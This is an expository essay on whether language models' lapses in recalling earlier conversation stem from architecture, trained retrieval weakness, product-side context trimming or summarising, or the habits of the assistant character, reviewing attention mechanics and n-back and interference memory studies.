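# Working memory in language models: a real limit or a habit of the assistant character?

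## What the question is and what a model keeps of a conversation

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that uses one to write its side of a conversation. These assistants sometimes lose track of what a user told them, or ask for it again (re-asking), even though the user's words are still in the text the model is working from. One explanation is that the model has a limited working memory, roughly as people do. Another is that the model writes as a thoughtful, human-like assistant and so imitates the way thoughtful people forget things, double-check and ask again. A memory limit calls for a different design or better training in recall, whereas a habit of speech might go away if the instructions changed.

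Suppose a user is planning a dinner with an assistant's help. In the second turn (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), the user mentions a nut allergy. They go on to discuss the number of guests, the size of the oven and the budget. In the ninth turn, the user asks for a final menu, and the assistant asks whether there are any allergies it should know about.

### What the model has at turn nine

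*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the context w₁ … wₙ, a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The model can draw only on the context and its weights, which are numbers fixed by training and the same for every user.

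The model's weights do not change between turn eight and turn nine, so the model has to receive the conversation again as input. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the developer's program sends the earlier messages along with the new one. A developer can instead send a pointer to the previous response and let OpenAI's servers supply the rest, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input. Claude also receives the conversation again each time. According to *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, the input at each turn contains the whole conversation history plus the current message. So at turn nine the context holds eight user messages, eight replies and the ninth message, and the sentence about nuts is still there word for word.

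The conversation also fits easily in the context window, the most text a model can take at once. Nine turns about dinner might fill five pages. The window is a million tokens for the current Claude models and 200,000 for some older ones, and 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

How does the model get from the ninth message back to the second? Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer does this by attention. In each of its layers the network computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. At position t it compares the query qₜ with the key kᵢ of every position i up to and including t, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

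a(t,i) = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d), with j running from 1 to t

outputₜ = Σᵢ a(t,i) vᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. A layer runs many such comparisons in parallel and passes the results to the next layer. When the model starts its ninth reply, a query for something like "restrictions on food" can match the keys at "allergic" and "nuts" in turn two, and the values at those positions then help determine the first word of the reply.

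No term in this formula prevents the model from attending to turn two. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, attribute recent models' very good recall on long texts to this ability to attend to any previous token. But the model may still fail to recall the nut sentence. The attention weights sum to one and are split across every token in the context, so the nut sentence may get only a tiny share. The queries and keys are also computed with trained weights, so whether the query at turn nine matches the right key depends on what training taught the network to match.

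The software stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them all for every new token. This is safe because each position draws only on positions before it, so nothing later in the conversation changes the key and value for "nuts". When the question arrives at turn nine, the model can consult the vectors stored at turn two but can't revise them to take account of the question. Providers often keep this store between requests, which they call prompt caching, and delete it after some idle time. Deleting it loses no information, because running the same text through the same weights gives the same keys and values again, though recomputing them takes time and costs money.

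### Designs that compress the past and products that edit it

Other designs keep less of the conversation. A fixed-state recurrent model stores one state of constant size instead of a list of past positions, and updates it with each token: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the new token. By turn nine, the state is no larger than it was after the first word of the dinner conversation, and it still contains the allergy only if the update rule kept it through everything about ovens and budgets. A finite state cannot record an unlimited input, so with enough text some information is lost. In sliding-window attention, each position attends only to the most recent w tokens, say a thousand. If the nut sentence is three thousand tokens back, no position in turn nine can read it directly, but some information about it may still arrive through positions in between: one reads the sentence in one layer,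 a later one reads that position in the next layer, and so on. Some models mix sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, and the makers of commercial assistants do not always publish which they use.

Far more often, the product probably drops the text before the model runs. Percy Chat, a small chat service, sends the model at most 48,000 characters of history (about 12,000 tokens) on its free plan and trims the oldest messages beyond that. The user still sees the full conversation on screen. Percy Chat's *Message length and context limits* tells users that when a model seems to have forgotten something from much earlier in a long thread, "this is usually why". If a user pasted a few long recipes at turn five, the message mentioning the allergy could be trimmed by turn nine.

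The larger companies summarise. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that when a conversation nears the window limit and the user has enabled code execution, Claude summarises the earlier messages to make room, while the app keeps the full history for reference. Developers can have the same done through the programming interface, where it is called compaction. A summary of eight turns about dinner may leave out the nut allergy, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarising instructions for cases "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs". OpenAI returns an encrypted compacted item that it calls "opaque", so a developer cannot read it to check whether it mentions the allergy. Claude's servers can also clear old tool results and old reasoning by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* states that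 this happens before the prompt reaches Claude, while the developer's own program keeps the unedited history, so the developer's record can differ from what the model received.

Missing text can closely resemble a failing mind, as a bug at Anthropic showed in the spring of 2026. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, normally keeps that reasoning in the history so that the model can later see why it made its earlier edits. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it went on clearing the reasoning at every turn after that. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company could not at first reproduce the problems in its own use and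 tests, and that engineers took over a week to find the cause of this one, which they fixed on 10 April. The model's weights had not changed, and no user messages were missing. With a similar bug in the dinner conversation, the assistant would still have the sentence about nuts but would have lost its own note that the cake recipe uses almond flour.

### Two things that people call working memory

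*Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes short-term memory as a small store whose contents fade after about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch recast it as working memory to stress that people actively manipulate what is in the store while they reason, learn and follow what others say. *How Prediction Based on Sequence Detection in the Cerebellum* quotes Nelson Cowan's definition of working memory as "the small amount of information that can be held in mind and ..." in carrying out a task, so holding information without using it would not qualify.

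George Miller put the capacity of human working memory at seven chunks, give or take two, and Cowan later revised that to four, give or take one. A chunk is whatever the person has learned to treat as a unit, so "nut allergy" is one chunk and an unfamiliar six-digit number may be several. Psychologists still dispute what kind of limit this is. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two theories. On the "slots" theory, a person holds about four items precisely and loses the rest. On the "resource" theory, a person can hold any number of items, but each less precisely as the number grows. If a host tried to remember six guests' dietary requirements, the slots theory predicts that she would forget about two of them, while the resource theory predicts that she would remember all six imprecisely and might be unsure whether a guest avoids nuts or shellfish.

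Attention over a stored context has no counterpart to the four chunks. *Characterizing cognitive aging of working memory and executive function in animal models* also says that working memory concerns information "no longer present in the environment", a condition that attention over a stored context does not meet. A host who reads the allergy off a card on the kitchen counter is not using working memory. Sources differ on whether a model's context is more like the card or the host's memory. Anthropic's documentation calls the context window a "working memory" for the model. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) object to this usage in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*. A psychologist testing a person shows letters one at a time and removes each before showing the next, whereas a researcher testing a model leaves the whole list in the context, where the model can look back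 at it. Huang, Sun and colleagues reserve the term for information that appears nowhere in the text.

Reading something from the context and holding something unwritten are separate abilities, and evidence about one does not settle the other. The allergy question is about the first. For an example of the second, suppose the user says in turn three, "Choose a dessert, but keep it secret until the end," and the assistant agrees. No dessert appears in the conversation, so if the model has chosen one, it exists only in the model's internal activations. Shanahan and colleagues doubt that there is one. Using the game of twenty questions, they argue that the model commits to no object and makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones.

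The transformer design does not obviously rule out a real choice of dessert. The keys and values at turn three encode more than which words appear there, and later positions can use them, so in principle they could encode a choice of panna cotta. But the text and the weights fully determine those vectors, so a dessert stored this way would have to be the same every time the software ran the same text.

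A model that reasons in writing can avoid the difficulty by writing "panna cotta" in its hidden reasoning. It can then read the secret from the context for as long as the reasoning stays there. Anthropic's servers keep earlier reasoning by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but on earlier Opus models they remove it, including the secret, at the next user turn.

### The model and the character it writes

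A base model is a network that has been through only pre-training, in which developers train it to predict text from a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such text well requires some model of what the people in it want, what they believe and how they talk. Given the dinner conversation up to the ninth message, a base model continues it in whatever way is probable for a text of that kind. The caterer will remember the nut allergy if the text reads like a chat with an attentive caterer. But if it reads like a comic sketch about a hopeless waiter, the probable next line is the waiter asking about allergies again, and a good predictor will write that line. The model's memory hasn't failed in that case, and the model may well have had to keep track of the allergy to get the joke right.

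Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, though a crude assistant needs no further training. Marks and colleagues mention an early system in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant at the start of the context and let the model continue the pattern. Developers today also adjust the weights so that replies they judge helpful, accurate and thoughtful become more probable. This can change how the assistant talks and how well the network does a task, but not necessarily both. If raters like a clarifying question before a recommendation, the model will learn to ask more clarifying questions. If developers train it on long documents with questions about the opening pages, it may get better at finding information far back in the context.

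The assistant character is the speaker that this process produces. Marks and colleagues call it the Assistant and separate it sharply from the network, as one would separate a character from the novelist. On their account, pre-training teaches the network to write many characters, and post-training selects one and refines it. They do not claim to have invented the idea, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. Shanahan and colleagues hold a looser version, in which the model keeps a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation proceeds, but never settles on one. If the assistant's replies in turns three to eight in the example were a little scatterbrained, the looser version implies that a scatterbrained ninth reply has become more likely.

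Some evidence suggests that the assistant character draws on human examples. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* reports that in several open-weights models (models whose weights anyone can download), assistant-like behaviour goes with a pattern of activity close to that for helpful human professionals. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that a model trained on stories about human characters can carry their traits over into the Assistant. Since human professionals have human memories, the Assistant could conceivably have acquired some of their forgetting along with their way of behaving.

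### Five explanations of one question

Why, then, does the assistant ask about allergies at turn nine? There are at least five possible answers.

The model may never have received the sentence about nuts. On the missing-text explanation, the product trimmed it or left it out of a summary, so it was sensible for the model to ask. Checking this requires seeing the exact input the model received, which an ordinary user cannot do. Complaints about forgetful chatbots, however numerous, are therefore poor evidence about models.

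If a limit is architectural, no training could make a model of that design do the task. That can be true of a recurrent model with a small state and a long enough conversation. It is very hard to believe of a transformer with full attention and nine short turns, since the design lets one position read another a few thousand tokens back, and assistants do this all the time. The claim is more plausible when the information is unwritten. Huang and colleagues conclude from their tests that the fault is "a fundamental architectural deficiency", but the failure of the seventeen trained models they tested does not show that every possible set of weights would fail.

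Learned retrieval failure means that the design allows the task but the trained weights do it badly. The query at turn nine might match the wrong key, perhaps because the user said in turn five that her sister cannot eat shellfish and the two mentions interfere with each other. Or the model might retrieve the allergy in a middle layer but fail to use it when choosing the next word. Such failures become more common with length. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot". The warning does not identify the cause, so part of the decline might come from the design.

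On the character-habit explanation, the model can use the allergy information but asks about it because the speaker it is writing would ask. A conscientious caterer confirms allergies before she commits to a menu, even if she has them in her notes. If so, the information should affect other parts of the model's output. For example, the same reply might offer a provisional menu without nuts. The question should also disappear when the model writes as some other kind of speaker, so the explanation can be tested by changing the speaker.

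The last possibility is that the model is doing a different task from the one the user intended. The user's ninth message might have read "now do the menu for Saturday", with the same dinner in mind. If the model took Saturday to be another party with other guests, it makes sense for it to ask about their allergies. If this is a mistake, it is about what the user wanted. Experimenters can easily overlook such misunderstandings because they know what their instructions were supposed to mean. Huang and colleagues probably saw one when they had models think of a number and then guessed at it. Most of the models nearly always answered "No", as though estimating the chance that a guess would be right.

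### Why "architecture or character" leaves cases out

These lapses could come from the model's design, its trained weights, or the assistant character. Discussions of them tend to consider only the design and the character. Since a transformer can read its own context, someone choosing between those two will rule out the design and conclude that the character is responsible. That doesn't follow, because a network can learn to do something badly even when its design allows it to do it well, and that weakness would remain whichever character is speaking.

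Language models also have many defects of this sort outside memory. Marks and colleagues list several, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". The assistant character doesn't explain these errors, since a helpful professional would not make them. Marks and colleagues explain them by comparing the network to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the error, or may have been unable to write the character more accurately, perhaps because the author believes it too. They think errors like the "strawberry" miscount are probably of the second kind, where the network's limitations keep it from accurately portraying an assistant who should know the answer. So even in the theory that gives the character its largest role, the character determines what the assistant tries to do, but how well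 it succeeds depends on the network's abilities.

In the dinner example, an author could write a caterer who double-checks, or could lose track of chapter two and have the caterer ask a question already answered there. The line on the page would be identical in both cases. Showing that training produced the question does not tell us which case it is, because a character habit and a retrieval failure are both learned and both are in the same weights. Finding that the question became more common after post-training does not settle it either, because post-training can damage retrieval as well as teach the habit of double-checking.

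Both explanations can also be true at once. Suppose the weights retrieve the allergy poorly, so that by turn nine the model has only a faint indication that someone at the dinner can't eat something. A reckless character would suggest the almond cake anyway, but a careful one would ask about dietary restrictions, and the user would see only that question, not the poor retrieval behind it.

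## Memory tests borrowed from psychology

If a human caterer kept asking about allergies, a psychologist could check whether her memory was to blame by giving her a memory test unrelated to food. Researchers have given language models such tests, most often the n-back task, which Wayne Kirchner introduced in 1958. The participant sees items one at a time and says whether each matches the item n places earlier. A person has to keep the last n items in mind and update the list whenever a new one appears. A model can look back at the whole list, so for it the task tests whether it can find the right item in its context. The model has to find a letter three places back by position, because nothing about the letter itself marks it as the right one, whereas it can find a nut allergy by looking for text about food.

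Here is a 2-back sequence of seven letters:

| Place | Letter | Letter two back | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | no match |
| 2 | T | none | no match |
| 3 | K | K | match |
| 4 | K | T | no match (lure: K was one back) |
| 5 | R | K | no match |
| 6 | T | K | no match |
| 7 | K | R | no match (lure: K was three back) |

The fourth and seventh letters are lures, meaning that each matches an earlier letter at a nearby but wrong distance. Someone who relies on a vague sense of having just seen a K will call both matches. Someone who slips into comparing each letter with the one before it will call the fourth letter a match and miss the real match at the third.

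Accuracy is a poor score for this task because most letters are non-matches. If 8 of 24 letters are matches, a participant who always answers "no match" is right 67% of the time. Psychologists therefore prefer d', which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of matches that the participant calls matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches they call matches. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Always answering "no match" gives a d' of 0. Catching 6 of the 8 matches while wrongly accepting 4 of the 16 non-matches gives about 1.35.

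### Did GPT-3.5 run out of memory or do the wrong task?

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) was the first n-back study of a language model. Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. The model could answer only "m" for a match or "-" for a non-match. Its d' fell steeply as n rose, to around 1 at 3-back. Gong and colleagues treated a d' of 1 as the sign that memory was full, so they concluded that GPT-3.5 had a capacity of about three, much like people, whose scores also drop at 3-back. They suggested that the pattern might reflect "a fundamental constraint that emerged from the architecture of the model".

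Some of Gong and colleagues' other results don't fit this conclusion well. GPT-4's d' was above 1 in all 30 of its 3-back sequences, and they didn't try longer distances because of the cost of running it. Six smaller models could not reliably beat the threshold even at 1-back, which only requires noticing that two successive letters are the same. It seems more likely that those models failed to interpret the task correctly than that they couldn't hold even one letter. And when the letters were replaced with an X somewhere in a grid, GPT-3.5 tended to do better with larger grids. A capacity of about three items does not obviously explain why more possible positions for the X would help.

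Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2024), in *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models*, showed their models all the items at once. A person could then reread the items instead of remembering them, but for a model the main difference is that its own earlier answers no longer come between the letters. Zhang and colleagues reported that larger models still had trouble, and that scores varied with the prompting strategy. They acknowledged that the smaller models might not have understood what they were being asked to do. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, pointed out that the study did not control for this.

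Hu and Lewis set out to measure that misunderstanding. They reused the letter sequences from Gong and colleagues, but after each letter the model had to name the letter n places back before saying whether the two were identical. This showed which letter the model was comparing with the current one. Each trial began with a full 24-letter example that included the correct answers. All eight models named the right letter every time at 1-back. At 2-back, the four weakest named it between 9% and 15% of the time, GPT-3.5 51% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B, the best, 99% of the time.

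Their counterfactual measure is the probability a model assigns to answers that would be correct for a different task. Suppose the instructions are for 2-back and the sequence has reached the seventh letter in the table above. The letter to name is R for 2-back, T for 1-back and K for 3-back. Hu and Lewis wrote out all three sets of answers for a whole sequence, fed each to the model, and recorded the average log probability it gave to the named letters. They call this P(n,m), where n is the distance in the instructions and m is the distance used in the supplied answers. If the model is doing the task it was given, P(n,m) should be highest when m equals n.

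Given 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest model, assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers. A worked example narrowed the gap between the 1-back and 2-back answers but didn't close it. Gemma 2 27B, a middling model, also favoured the 1-back answers when it had only the instructions, but favoured the 2-back answers after a worked example. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the 2-back answers with the instructions alone.

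If a person consistently named the letter one back, an experimenter would normally conclude that they had misheard the instructions, because someone whose memory is failing should name all sorts of wrong letters, or none. But a model unable to retrieve the letter two back might fall back on the most recent one, and its answers would also look like 1-back. To check, Hu and Lewis drilled Qwen on sequences of only four letters and corrected it after each. In ten attempts it never got two in a row right. In the dialogue they published, Qwen names the letter one back almost everywhere, except at the end of sequences like V-N-C-N, where it correctly names the letter two back. So Qwen could probably retrieve the letter and was applying the wrong rule, although it may just have been copying the pattern of the corrected examples.

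The middling models made a different kind of error. Gemma 2 27B started by doing 2-back, but by halfway through the sequence it was more often doing 1-back. Hu and Lewis suspected that its own mistakes were misleading it, so they wrote the model's earlier answers for it. The more 1-back answers they put in, the more 1-back answers the model gave afterwards, despite the instructions. Putting in correct answers had a much weaker effect. We would expect a next-token predictor to do something like this, because a run of 1-back answers is good evidence that the text is a record of someone doing 1-back. This drift would look like a memory filling up on an accuracy curve.

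Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 93% of the time at 3-back, 75% at 8-back and 57% at 10-back. Guessing among the 20 letters in use would give about 5%. For every n up to 9, its probabilities peaked at the correct distance and fell off evenly on both sides, so its uncertainty was mostly about neighbouring letters. Hu and Lewis also gave it graded practice, with a worked sequence for 1-back, then 2-back and so on up to the distance being tested. This raised its 10-back score to 72%, even though it made the context much longer. The drill with short corrected sequences, however, lowered its 3-back score to 62%.

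These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current assistants. But Llama 3.1 70B is a transformer, and it can name the letter ten places back more than half the time, so the transformer design does not impose a limit at three. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suspect that the attention mechanism causes the gradual decline from 3-back to 10-back, because they found that attention becomes more spread out as n grows.

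### Many values and many pairs

If the models could hold only three items, simpler tests would also show it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weights models to repeat strings of digits. People can repeat about seven digits, but the models repeated strings of 50 almost without error. Reversing 15 digits was much harder, with accuracy ranging from 0% for Qwen2 7B to 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. All the digits were in the context in both tests. The difficulty came from having to retrieve them in an order that had not appeared there.

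To make plain retrieval fail, researchers have to give the model many similar items to choose among. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun repeatedly gave the same key a new value, then asked the model for the latest one. Psychologists call the effect of old values on memory for new ones proactive interference. In Wang and Sun's tests, the number of parameters in a model (its trained weights) explained about a quarter of the variation in resistance to this interference, while the size of the context window explained none.

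In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models a shuffled list in which each of 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "musical instrument", received between 3 and 300 values in turn. They then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category, using the same lists for both questions. Average accuracy on first values was 94% with 3 values per category and 96% with 50, then fell to 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Average accuracy on latest values fell from 94% with 3 to 3% with 300. With scores combined across list lengths, all 39 models did worse on latest values than on first values.

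The longest list has 13,800 pairs (46 × 300), far too many to fit in the sample's smallest context window of 8,000 tokens. Missing text may therefore explain part of the drop for some models. It can't easily explain the difference between the two questions, though, because software that trims a long text usually removes the beginning, which would hurt recall of the first values more.

In comparable experiments with people, new material usually disrupts memory of old material more than old material disrupts memory of new. A model imitating a forgetful person should therefore lose the first value and keep the latest, but the models kept the first and lost the latest. This is only modest evidence against a character habit, because the human pattern varies with the procedure and a model might imitate forgetting without getting its direction right. More than 97% of the wrong answers also carried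 no sign of uncertainty, whereas a person who had lost track would often say so. This too suggests that the models weren't imitating human forgetting, though the task asked for values and gave them little reason to comment.

Chattaraj and Raj attribute the errors to the architecture, arguing that attention inherently favours early text, but they acknowledge that they did not look inside any model to test the mechanisms they propose. They also report a transformer that hardly shows the effect. On a combined scale that runs to about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones. OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out reasoning before it answers, scored 186 for first values and only 22 for latest ones. The formula gives 22 to a model that is perfect with 3 values per category and gets nothing right with 10 or more. It seems unlikely that a model able to find the first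 of 300 values cannot find the last of 10. More likely, o1 was answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. With 200 or more values, accuracy on latest values also tended to be either above 85% or below 5% from one list to the next. If a store of fixed size caused the errors, lists of the same length ought to give similar scores.

A test can also leave every value unchanged and increase the number of pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, a September 2026 preprint from a small company. They gave models K pairs, each linking an entity to a task, followed by some distracting text and then a sentence to complete, "The task for [entity] is:". They compared the scores the model gave to the possible next tokens and counted it right if the correct task scored highest. The model didn't write a reply, so there was no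 room for an assistant to hedge, explain or ask a question.

The researchers measured capacity in two ways. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, they fitted a smooth curve to recall and found the K at which it had fallen halfway from its one-pair level to chance. In a fit to 11 models from four families, this K grew roughly as N^0.82, where N is the parameter count. For a wider set of models, up to 12 billion parameters, they recorded the smallest tested K at which recall fell below that halfway point. These thresholds ranged from 3 to 24, the highest K tested. The median was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. In the older Pythia family, the threshold stayed between 3 and 6 across a 29-fold increase in model size. Since all of these models are transformers, these differences suggest that capacity depends a good deal on what the network learned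 in training. But newer recipes differ from old ones in many ways, and the recipe effect did not appear in the smaller set of models once the researchers controlled for size.

The study compared four released stages of OLMo-2, from the base model to the finished assistant, and the threshold was 16 at every stage. Post-training therefore didn't improve or damage retrieval enough to move the threshold. The scale is coarse, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, so smaller changes in recall could have gone undetected. Completing a sentence may also not bring out the assistant character, so the test could miss a habit that appears only when the assistant is talking.

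### Running totals, and how much a model may write

In the tests so far, the right answer was somewhere in the context. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks for an answer that the model has to work out. In one item, Leo has 15 points, James has 18 and Carol has 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, Leo loses 2, and then he loses 3, and the model has to say that he now has 12. The text gives the starting numbers and the changes but not Leo's running total, so the test combines reading from the context with working out something that isn't written there. Hou and colleagues told the model to reply with only the final number and cut it off after 16 tokens. The prompt also tells the model that it cannot refer back to the initial state, although that state is still in the context, so a model could obey only by pretending to have a memory like a person's.

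Across 18 models, accuracy was 85% for a single change and 32% for three to seven changes. No model got more than 2 out of 20 items right with 50 or more changes. When Hou and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and asked the models to think step by step, accuracy for three to seven changes rose to 88%. A model that writes "Leo now has 17" can read the total back from the context and do only one sum at a time.

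Not all of that rise was due to better tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 in the original test because it hit the 16-token limit every time. With the limit raised to 512 and the prompt unchanged, it ended on the right number in all 60 cases. None of those replies consisted of just one number, as the prompt had asked. The assistant's habit of giving more than a bare answer had turned a perfect performance into a score of zero. That habit probably comes from post-training, although the study includes no base model for comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14 to 60 under the same change.

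Other models did get the sums wrong. With the longer limit and the original prompt, Llama 3.3 70B rose only from 31 to 35 out of 60, but it reached 60 when it had to write its steps. The original test therefore ranks Llama far above Sonnet, although Sonnet could solve every item and Llama could not reliably do so without written steps. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, scored 56 without written steps, so the transformer design does not rule out tracking a handful of changes silently.

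Hou and colleagues also changed the instructions while keeping the 16-token limit. In a system message (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), they told the model that it was "a precise arithmetic assistant" and should give no explanation. Opus 4.5 then scored 52 instead of 14. The gain looks like the effect of a different character, but they also reworded the question, so either change could have caused it.

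### Why n-back scores disagree

The answer format matters in n-back for the same reason. A model that may write only "m" or "-" has to find the earlier letter and compare it with the current one before it writes anything. If it first writes the earlier letter, as Hu and Lewis required, the comparison becomes easy because the two letters are next to each other in the text. Hu and Lewis also had the models recite the current letter, the letter one back and the letter two back each time. To fill in "two back", a model can copy what it wrote under "one back" on the previous turn, without counting. Even the weakest models improved a great deal. Hu and Lewis set these results aside because people in an n-back test have no time to recite the list.

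Gong and colleagues had tried something that sounds similar. They told GPT-3.5 to think step by step, but to give its reasoning after its "m" or "-" answer. Reasoning that comes after an answer cannot affect that answer, but it stays in the context and could help on later turns. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better at 2-back, but at 3-back it was again close to the threshold.

Recent results still differ on how well models do. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues report near-ceiling scores, while *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a steep decline. Liang and colleagues showed models an X in a grid, as either text or an image, and allowed only "m" or "-" as answers. At 2-back and 3-back, the d' of Qwen2.5 7B dropped close to zero in several conditions, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and two Llama models showed the same decline.

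They then measured how strongly the model favoured "m" over "-" by taking the difference between their log probabilities. If the model was following the 3-back rule, this difference should be larger when the X was in the same place three steps earlier. Instead, whatever the instructions were, the difference best distinguished cases where the X had been in the same place one step earlier. So these newer models behaved much like the weak models in Hu and Lewis's study, although only one group had to name letters.

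Liang and colleagues also found that larger grids probably help because they produce fewer lures. In a 3×3 grid, the X keeps returning to recently used squares, which creates lures, and in more than half of the 3×3 sequences at 1-back the model answered "no match" almost throughout. This explains much of Gong and colleagues' puzzling result with GPT-3.5, and it means two n-back tests with the same n can differ a lot in difficulty.

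The best available comparison involves five models that appear both in Hu and Lewis's study and in the one by de Langis and colleagues. De Langis and colleagues seem to have allowed only "m" or "-", to judge from a reasoning trace that they print. The table gives percentages for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back in that order:

| Model | Named the right letter (Hu and Lewis) | Accuracy (de Langis and colleagues) |
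|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100, 99, 93 | 93, 82, 82 |
| Qwen2 72B | 100, 81, 84 | 78, 74, 70 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100, 57, 36 | 91, 72, 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100, 15, 20 | 99, 75, 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100, 14, 17 | 76, 68, 67 |

The two columns measure different things. A model is unlikely to name the right letter out of 20 by luck, but it can score 67% by always answering "no match" if a third of the letters are matches, as they were in Gong and colleagues' sequences. So Llama 3.1 8B's scores of 68% and 67% may be no better than its 14% and 17%. The comparison is more informative for the two largest models. In Hu and Lewis's tests, naming the right letter nearly always led to the right verdict, so Llama 3.1 70B must have judged about 99% of letters correctly at 2-back, compared with 82% in the other study. At 1-back, where there is hardly anything to remember, Qwen2 72B named the letters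 perfectly but scored 78% on judging matches.

The answer format may not explain these differences, because the two studies also differ in other ways. Hu and Lewis began each trial with a full worked sequence. De Langis and colleagues averaged over 30 versions of the prompt. To save memory, they also ran the models of 27 billion parameters or more with weights rounded to 4 bits, which can reduce accuracy. Nobody seems to have run the same n-back sequences through the same model with only the answer format changed, as Hou and colleagues did for running totals.

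Model size doesn't reliably predict scores either. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family in Hu and Lewis's tests, but in de Langis and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 89% at 2-back and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 74%. The larger model may have done worse because its weights were rounded, or the prompts may have suited the smaller one better. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size, training data and post-training at once, so we can't attribute a newer model's better score to any one of these.

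The effect of post-training on n-back performance is unknown. Developers had already trained nearly all the models in these studies to follow instructions or to chat, and none of the studies compares a base model with the assistant made from it. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because a base model might fail by not treating the instructions as instructions. The assistant's higher score would then show better understanding of the task rather than better memory.

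### What a falling accuracy curve can show

A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If a model names the letter ten places back far more often than chance, its design and weights make that possible, even if it fails later. A low score shows only that this model, with these weights, failed with this prompt.

A model that scores 67% at 3-back, with 8 matches in 24 letters, might be answering "no match" every time. It might be doing 1-back, which would give about the same score because, with 20 possible letters, successive letters would rarely match by chance. Or it might retrieve the right letter on some turns and guess on the others. Always answering "no match" gives a d' of exactly 0, but d' does not reliably distinguish the other two possibilities when the model rarely retrieves the right letter. The letters the model names are better evidence, because they show which position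 it was reading from. But a run of 1-back answers could still come from either a misread instruction or a model that falls back on the latest letter when it cannot find the right one.

Accuracy is even less informative about the assistant character. If every test uses the same assistant, a habit of that assistant lowers the score just as a weakness in retrieval does, as happened with Sonnet 4.5. In a test like the one with Leo's points, the final number also doesn't show whether the model kept a running total as it read or went back over the whole list at the end. Hou and colleagues make the same point about their own data. Distinguishing the two methods requires measuring the model's activations while it reads the list.

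## What happens inside a model when it makes a memory error

When a model wrongly reports that two letters match, researchers cannot tell from the answer whether it compared the wrong letter or found the right one and misjudged it. If the model's weights are public, they can investigate by recording its attention weights and activations as it reads. They can also alter some of those activations, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see whether the answer changes.

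### How much attention one letter can get

Attention weights sum to one, so the letter a model needs (the target) competes with every other token for a share. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gives a lower bound on that share. If the target's score is at least D higher than the score of each of K rivals, then

weight on the target ≥ 1 / (1 + K e^(−D))

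The score here is the term q·k/√d in the attention formula, and softmax converts scores into weights. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a rival whose score is D lower than the target's has e^(−D) times the target's weight. If all K rivals score exactly D lower, their combined weight is K e^(−D) times the target's, so the target's weight is 1/(1 + K e^(−D)). If some rivals score lower still, the target's weight is higher.

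To guarantee the target a weight of 0.9 against K rivals, the gap D must be at least ln(9K). At the last letter of a 24-letter sequence, the target has 23 rivals, so D must be about 5.3. In a context of 100,000 tokens it has 99,999 rivals, and D must be about 13.7. A gap of 5.3 would then guarantee the target only 0.2% of the attention. So a model that easily picks out one item in a short list could fail to do so in a long document. But the required gap grows by only about 0.7 each time the number of rivals doubles, and the formula sets no limit on the gap that training can produce.

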